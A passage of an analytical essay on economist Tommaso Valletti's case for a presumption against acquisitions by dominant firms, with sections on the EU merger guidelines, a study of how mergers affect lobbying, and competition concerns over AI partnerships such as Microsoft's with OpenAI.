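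The authority would name the companies in advance. A company could qualify through its turnover, its stock market value or the share of the population it serves. Lancieri and Valletti leave the figures open but point to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. Its thresholds are either €7.5 billion of EU turnover or €75 billion of market value, plus 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company could also qualify if, for example, it held 30% of its industry or the industry's four largest firms together held more than 50%. The authority would define industries by official categories. Lancieri and Valletti concede in *Why Rebuttable Structural Presumptions Improve Merger Review* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that these categories may be less accurate than markets defined case by case, but say they are cheaper to use and harder to manipulate.

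A listed company would have to report every acquisition. To get one approved, it would need to prove that it could not achieve the same benefits by investing its own money or through a licence or other contract, and that consumers or suppliers would clearly gain. It would commit to the size and timing of those gains, and the authority could undo the merger if they did not appear.

The standard of proof would rise with the company's size, its profit margins and the price of the deal. Price matters because a very high one may mean the buyer is paying to remove a competitor. In 2023 Valletti had wanted margins and price to help trigger the presumption. He also told The Capitol Forum that he would make it almost impossible for the most dominant companies to overcome the presumption. Smaller companies would stay under the existing rules.

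The proposal puts the burden of proof on the companies because they know their own products, costs and plans. DG COMP has about a thousand staff for the whole EU economy and must currently prove its case before a deadline. A company can therefore gain from delay and confusion, but under the proposal it would lose if it proved nothing.

Valletti says that the rule would have stopped the WhatsApp deal. Applying the steps to the facts of 2014 suggests that he is right.

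| Step | Facebook and WhatsApp |
|---|---|
| Is the buyer large enough? | Yes: about 1.2 billion monthly users and a market value of about $170 billion |
| How strict should the test be? | Very strict: both companies ran messaging services, and the price was over 1,800 times WhatsApp's annual revenue |
| Could the buyer have invested instead? | Yes: it already had Messenger |
| Would a contract have been enough? | Perhaps, for example an agreement to exchange messages between the two services |
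| Would consumers clearly gain? | Hard to prove: WhatsApp dropped its small annual fee in 2016, but might have done so anyway |

If Facebook had borne the burden of proof, it would still have had no reason to volunteer the Onavo charts, which were evidence against it, but withholding them would no longer have helped it. It is less certain whether users would now be better off. An independent WhatsApp might have become a strong competitor to Facebook, kept its fee, or sold itself to Google.

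### The objections

Critics say that a presumption would block mergers that bring real savings. Lancieri and Valletti reply that a company could still prove those savings. But Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission has never cleared a harmful merger because its efficiencies outweighed the harm. If that continued, the presumption would in practice be a ban. Lancieri and Valletti expect authorities to get better at judging efficiencies when decisions depend more on them. Valletti also thinks few benefits require a merger. He cites Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics, who argued at a 2023 conference that companies can increasingly get the same benefits through contracts.

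A ban would also block harmless deals. Amazon abandoned its purchase of iRobot, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners, in January 2024 after the Commission objected. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and its main Chinese manufacturer took it over. Its sales were already falling before Amazon withdrew, so the purchase might not have saved it, but the case shows that opposing a merger can also do harm. Lancieri and Valletti accept that some harmless mergers would be blocked, but argue that approving a harmful one is worse in a concentrated market, because a company that is refused a merger can still grow on its own.

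Start-up founders often hope to sell to a large company, and might invent less if they could not. Denicolò and Polo, whose earlier work Valletti had dismissed, examined this in "Acquisitions, Innovation and the Entrenchment of Monopoly". According to Bocconi University, they found that acquisitions encourage invention at first. But each one can give the dominant company more data and more loyal customers, which makes it harder to challenge. Later founders have less chance of surviving independently, so they must accept a lower price, and fewer try. If this effect is strong enough, banning acquisitions increases innovation in the long run. This supports Valletti's focus on the strength of the buyer, though the model cannot show how strong the effect is in any real market.

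Other critics defend judging each merger on its own evidence. The International Center for Law & Economics (2024) opposed presumptions based on market share in Canada, arguing that neither economic research nor US experience supported them. Lancieri and Valletti cite a review of studies of approved mergers, which found that prices rose after about half of them. They see this as a failure, since authorities had examined those mergers and expected no harm. But a rule that presumed harm in all of them would often have been wrong, because prices did not rise in the other half. Economists also tend to study mergers that already looked suspicious, so the share among all approved mergers may be lower. These figures support tougher review more clearly than a near-ban.

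According to the OECD, Canadian law now presumes harm if the merged firm's share exceeds 30%, or if concentration passes a set level and the merger raises it by a set amount. Lancieri and Valletti consider this kind of rule, which the US guidelines also adopted in 2023, a step in the right direction. They object, however, that authorities must still define a market before they can calculate a share.

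### The dispute over consultants

Valletti distrusts case-by-case economics partly because of who supplies it. He told The Counterbalance that three consultancies, Compass Lexecon, Charles River Associates and RBB, dominate the work in Brussels, and that law firms tell them what to argue. In his account, their job is to create doubt by suggesting one possible benefit of a merger after another, each of which the authority has to disprove. He told The Capitol Forum that, to protect his reputation for independence, he had done no consulting since leaving the Commission.

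Valletti exaggerated the size of the business when he said that each of these firms earns billions of dollars a year. CRA's revenue in 2022 was about $590 million, and not all of it came from competition cases. Being paid to make an argument also doesn't make it wrong. Vodafone helped fund his own research on termination charges, and Caffarra worked for CRA when they wrote "How tech rolls".

Valletti is more convincing about the imbalance in resources. His team of 30 economists covered every case, while he says a company like Google could put hundreds of people on one. Under the current rules the authority must answer objections to its case, and even honest ones take time. Under his proposal consultants would still have work, but they would have to prove that a merger was beneficial.

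### What authorities have blocked since, and the new EU guidelines

In mid-2021 Valletti told The Counterbalance that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft had bought more than 1,000 companies in 20 years. He said that no authority had blocked any of these purchases, that 97% had received no review, and that the Commission had blocked nothing since he left.

Those figures are now out of date. The CMA first ordered Meta to sell Giphy in November 2021. The Commission blocked a merger of the South Korean shipbuilders Hyundai and Daewoo in January 2022, then Illumina's purchase of Grail, and then the travel site Booking's purchase of the flight agency eTraveli in 2023. It blocked no others up to the end of 2025. In the Booking case it argued, much as Valletti does, that a dominant company would strengthen its position by buying into a neighbouring market.

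His 2023 estimate that the Commission blocks about one merger a year is still roughly right. The Commission approved over 99% of the cases it reviewed in the past ten years, 95% of them without conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). These numbers make merger control look weaker than it is, because they leave out deals that companies abandoned under pressure or never attempted.

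The Commission adopted the final version of its new merger guidelines in December 2026, for mergers notified from January 2027. EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) lists the main changes, and a presumption against very large buyers is not among them. The guidelines cover killer acquisitions for the first time. They also introduce an "Innovation Shield" for deals that involve research projects and start-ups and that the Commission considers harmless. In the April 2026 draft, the shield generally protected a deal if the two companies did not overlap, according to Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*. Valletti would still want a very large buyer to justify such a deal.

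In *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, Barbini and Renié (2026) had argued for the European consumer organisation BEUC that mergers had on average reduced innovation and raised markups. But many respondents to the Commission's 2025 consultation had opposed a legal presumption of harm based on market shares, according to *A new approach to competition policy*. The draft guidelines kept market shares and concentration as indicators to interpret in context, as Gleiss Lutz's *Draft new EU merger guidelines* explains. They also listed the entrenchment of a dominant position as a theory of harm. This is close to Valletti's concern, but the Commission would still have to prove it.

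Guidelines could hardly have gone further, because the EU's highest court confirmed in 2023 that the Merger Regulation contains no presumption that a merger is harmful or that it is harmless. Reversing the burden of proof would require new legislation, which Valletti has asked for.

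## Mergers, lobbying and generative AI

Valletti argues that concentrated industries have too much influence over politics. In *The Trends and Cases That Will Define European Antitrust in 2025* (2025), a set of forecasts by Marco Botta, Valletti and two other academics, he wrote that the founders of antitrust had feared market power mainly because "it would subvert our democracies", not because it raised prices by 2% or 3%. According to The Counterbalance, he felt he had to take a stand after facing questions of political power at the Commission.

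In 1914, Louis Brandeis, later a US Supreme Court justice, suggested that firms with market power would also seek political power. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti tested this in *Political Power and Market Power* (2024) by asking whether American companies spend more on politics after they merge.

### Why a merger might increase lobbying

Suppose two firms sell the same product and want the government to tax competing imports. The tax would increase demand for their product, but they would lose part of the gain by undercutting each other. If they merged, they would keep more of the gain, so they would have more reason to lobby.

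In the study's model, the price is A + R − Q, where A is the size of the market, R is the protection the government grants and Q is the total quantity sold. Each unit costs 1 to make. Two competing firms earn a joint profit of 2(A + R − 1)²/9, while a monopoly earns (A + R − 1)²/4. At any given level of protection, a small increase is therefore worth 12.5% more to the monopoly than to the two competing firms combined.

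But a merger can also reduce lobbying. If one firm wants a rule and the other opposes it, they stop lobbying against each other once they have the same owner. Theory alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

Cowgill and colleagues used data from 1999 to 2017 on about 15,000 companies, most of them publicly traded. They matched mergers between these companies with records of federal lobbying and of donations by political action committees (PACs), the funds through which American companies support candidates. When companies that later merged are counted as one, only 16% ever lobbied.

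The study adds together the lobbying spending of companies that later merge, from the start of the data. Large companies lobby more, so comparing a merged company with its smaller predecessors would be misleading. If one company spends $300,000 and its future partner spends $200,000, their merger counts as raising lobbying only if the combined company spends more than $500,000.

Cowgill and colleagues then estimated the effect in two ways. First, they compared the change in spending after a merger with the trend at other companies, adjusting for revenue and, in some versions, for industry trends and the election calendar. This comparison could mislead if something else happened to a company at the same time as its merger, so they also used the fact that mergers come in waves. When a wave reaches an industry, companies that earn much of their revenue there become more likely to merge, whatever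 their plans for lobbying.

The table converts their half-yearly spending estimates into annual ones.

| Effect of an average merger | Before-and-after comparison | Merger waves |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying per year | +$138,000 to $149,000 | +$284,000 to $359,000 |
| PAC donations per year | +$8,000 to $9,000 | +$19,000 to $22,000 |
| Chance of starting an in-house lobbying team | +1.5 percentage points | +6.7 to 7.3 points |
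| Chance of starting a PAC | +1.6 to 1.7 points | +4.5 to 4.6 points |

The paper estimates the rise in lobbying at 15% to 35% of what merging companies usually spend. The evidence on donations is weaker, and some estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The merger-wave estimates may be higher because large companies respond more to the waves. Once a company sets up a lobbying team, it lobbies in 87% of the remaining half-years.

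The pattern broadly fits the theory. The before-and-after comparison shows a clear increase among companies with above-median revenue but not among smaller ones. The increase is also larger when the merging companies come from the same industry, where a merger is more likely to reduce competition. Trade associations also spend roughly $310,000 to $420,000 more a year for each merger in their industry.

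### What the study can and cannot show

Another explanation is that companies lobby to get their mergers approved. Cowgill and colleagues found little sign of extra lobbying in the six months before a merger was completed, even for deals large enough to require notification. This finding is plausible because US authorities asked for more information on fewer than 4% of notified deals each year in the 2010s.

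Another possibility is that a merger attracts hostile attention from politicians, and the company lobbies to defend itself. To check this, they used a measure of the share of a company's calls with investors that concerns political risk. This share did not generally rise after mergers, though only about a third of the sample had regular calls.

Neither method fully solves the problem that companies choose to merge. A new technology or regulation could start a merger wave and also give companies more to lobby about, in which case the second method would overstate mergers' effect on lobbying. The before-and-after results were similar when Cowgill and colleagues accounted for events that affected a whole industry in a particular half-year. Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani had earlier found no strong link between economic concentration and the concentration of lobbying spending across industries,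 although they did not look at mergers specifically.

The claim that this lobbying harms democracy has even less support. The study does not show what the extra money was for, whether it changed any law, or whether consumers lost. Companies may lobby for barriers against competitors, but may also support safety standards that benefit the public. An extra $140,000 to $360,000 a year would pay for perhaps one or two lobbyists, and hiring them is far from subverting a democracy. The paper describes its results as "far from conclusive".

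In *Political Power and Market Power*, a summary published in February 2025, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti go somewhat further. They describe a feedback loop in which market power brings political power, which then protects market power. Consumers would face both higher prices and worse regulation. The evidence supports the first step much better than the second. The summary also gives the rise in lobbying spending as $70,000 to $180,000 a year, but the paper's figures are for half a year.

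### The cost of waiting

Valletti introduced a webinar on generative AI in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. In the transcript, CEPR's *GEN AI & Market Power* (2023), he recalled that 20 years earlier people had argued that it was too early to assess internet platforms and that regulators should wait. Market power had followed, and he said that this time the weighing of "Type 1 vs Type 2 errors" should be "tilted in a certain direction".

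In merger control, a Type 1 error means blocking a harmless deal, and a Type 2 error means allowing a harmful one. Valletti did not say explicitly which error authorities should worry about more, but he clearly meant Type 2.

An invented example shows how this could change a decision. Suppose a deal has a 30% chance of being harmful. Allowing a harmful deal costs society 100, and blocking a harmless one costs 20. The expected cost is then 30 if the authority allows the deal and 14 if it blocks it, so it should block the deal even though the deal is probably harmless. But if new competitors would soon arrive and limit the damage to 30, the expected cost of allowing the deal would fall to 9, and the authority should allow it.

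The dispute is largely about how quickly markets recover. Cowan, Ormosi and Perkins (2024), in *New directions in competition policy*, quote the American legal scholar Frank Easterbrook, who wrote in 1984 that the economy corrects monopoly more readily than it corrects judges' mistakes. Valletti argues that internet platforms did not correct themselves. According to Cowan and colleagues, even Jorge Padilla, Valletti's opponent over Vodafone and Three, accepts that many economists have overestimated how well markets correct themselves.

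However, AI may not develop as the platforms did. At the webinar, Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, said that AI models might become new platforms that could challenge the established companies, but he thought AI was more likely to strengthen those companies, partly because they would build it into products people already used. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, feared a duopoly, with Google on one side and Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on the other.

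### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and about $13 billion in total by 2023. It also supplied the computing power and obtained the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products. This is an AI partnership, meaning an investment, cloud, licensing or hiring deal between a large technology company and an AI developer that stops short of a full takeover.

Such deals are hard to review because merger control applies only when one company gains enough influence over another. Under EU law, the buyer must be able to exercise decisive influence on a lasting basis. UK law requires only "material influence" over a company's policy. It also treats a move from material influence to actual control of that policy as a new merger.

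In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered him a job, but within five days he was back at OpenAI. Microsoft then received a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024. The European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority both looked into whether Microsoft now had control of OpenAI.

The Commission concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, though it continued to ask about exclusive terms in their contracts. In March 2025 the CMA found that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control. The CMA normally has only four months after a deal becomes public to open a full investigation, so it was years too late to challenge the original investment. It said it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns.

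In 2019 few people would have seen a reason to investigate Microsoft's ties to OpenAI. OpenAI had almost no revenue, so even a full purchase would probably have fallen below the EU's turnover thresholds, as Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp did. By the time OpenAI became important, Microsoft had already had influence over it for years. This fits Valletti's warning about waiting, although an authority acting in 2019 would have had to predict ChatGPT.

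Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI has since loosened in some ways. A restructuring in October 2025 gave Microsoft a stake of about 27%, then worth about $135 billion, and rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, but Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

Cristina Caffarra's 2020 column with Crawford and Valletti discussed reverse killer acquisitions. In a 2024 chapter for the AI Now Institute, a US research group, she applied the idea to AI partnerships. The concern is that Microsoft would have built a stronger rival to OpenAI if it had lacked access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft started releasing its own large models in 2025, but nobody can know how soon it would have done so without that access.

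In the January 2025 forecasts with Botta, Valletti's own warning about AI was about public money and data rather than partnerships. He feared that European governments would hand the money and data to "the usual Big Tech", which he thought would strangle local start-ups and leave the EU and the UK dependent on foreign companies for decades.

His proposed presumption against acquisitions by very large buyers might not solve the problem of partnerships, because it favours contracts over mergers and a partnership is largely a set of contracts. Unless the rule also covered partial stakes and exclusive terms, it could encourage more deals like Microsoft's.

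### Do partnerships create competition?

The best argument for partnerships is that they fund new competitors. Training a leading model requires more computing power than most start-ups can afford. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and with Google's own models. Without such money, Google might have faced fewer serious rivals. The duopoly that Acemoglu feared has not appeared, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download and adapt.

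But AI developers can compete with each other even when suppliers have market power over the inputs their models need. Anthropic competes with Google and also buys computing power from it. At the webinar, Caffarra listed data, chips, cloud services and skilled staff among the scarce inputs. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that regulators in the US and Europe are investigating the risk of monopoly in key parts of the AI supply chain.

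How they should respond is also disputed. Peters (2026), in *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’*, presents a study, done for the technology industry association CCIA, that says ordinary competition law is enough. The EU would then act against harmful conduct after it occurred, instead of extending the Digital Markets Act to generative AI. This avoids writing detailed rules for a market that changes every few months, but it means waiting for harm, which Valletti warned against. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the EU's top antitrust enforcer sees reduced risk as a further benefit of keeping AI companies competing.

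### "Moribund" enforcement

Valletti was already pessimistic about European enforcement in general. In the January 2025 forecasts he called competition policy "moribund" and predicted that authorities would approve mergers they should have challenged, subject to conditions they could not enforce. He blamed the reports by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta for advocating more concentration, and the UK government for trying to restrain the CMA. But he thought an excessive focus on consumer welfare and efficiencies had weakened enforcement long before that.

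He wrote that the independence of regulators from politicians was "pretty dead". A week later the UK government replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business, which gave his claim some support.

Valletti said he expected little economic damage from the end of enforcement, which would mean going from one blocked merger a year to none. He also challenged his opponents to name one case in the EU or the UK where blocking a merger or imposing conditions had prevented investment or growth.

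This understates the effect of merger control, which also works through conditions such as the sale of DuPont's research organization. It is also hard to reconcile with his warning about how a single merger, between Vodafone and Three, would affect phone bills.

He was more constructive in May 2025 than in January, when he had written as if the argument were lost. *Fair play* (Dibb and Valletti, 2025), a report published by the think tank IPPR, urged the Labour government to use competition policy to renew the economy. It called for a robust policy with a more responsive regulator. It said that the CMA had struggled to prevent rising concentration and stagnant productivity, and also acknowledged that companies increasingly cited uncertainty about enforcement as a problem.

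The EU's 2026 draft merger guidelines bear out part of his forecast. In Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, lawyers at Slaughter and May described the draft as a recalibration that made efficiencies central to the assessment. Valletti had complained that authorities already paid too much attention to efficiencies.

Valletti's tone understates how hard it is to establish whether Europe has too little competition. One prominent study estimated that average US markups over marginal cost rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2018, but other economists dispute that competition has declined widely. Cowan and colleagues, two of whom work for economic consultancies, say there is much less evidence either way for Europe. The signs of weak enforcement they do see mostly involve mergers between direct competitors, not purchases in neighbouring markets. They also say it is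 hard to assess whether large companies have damaged democracy.
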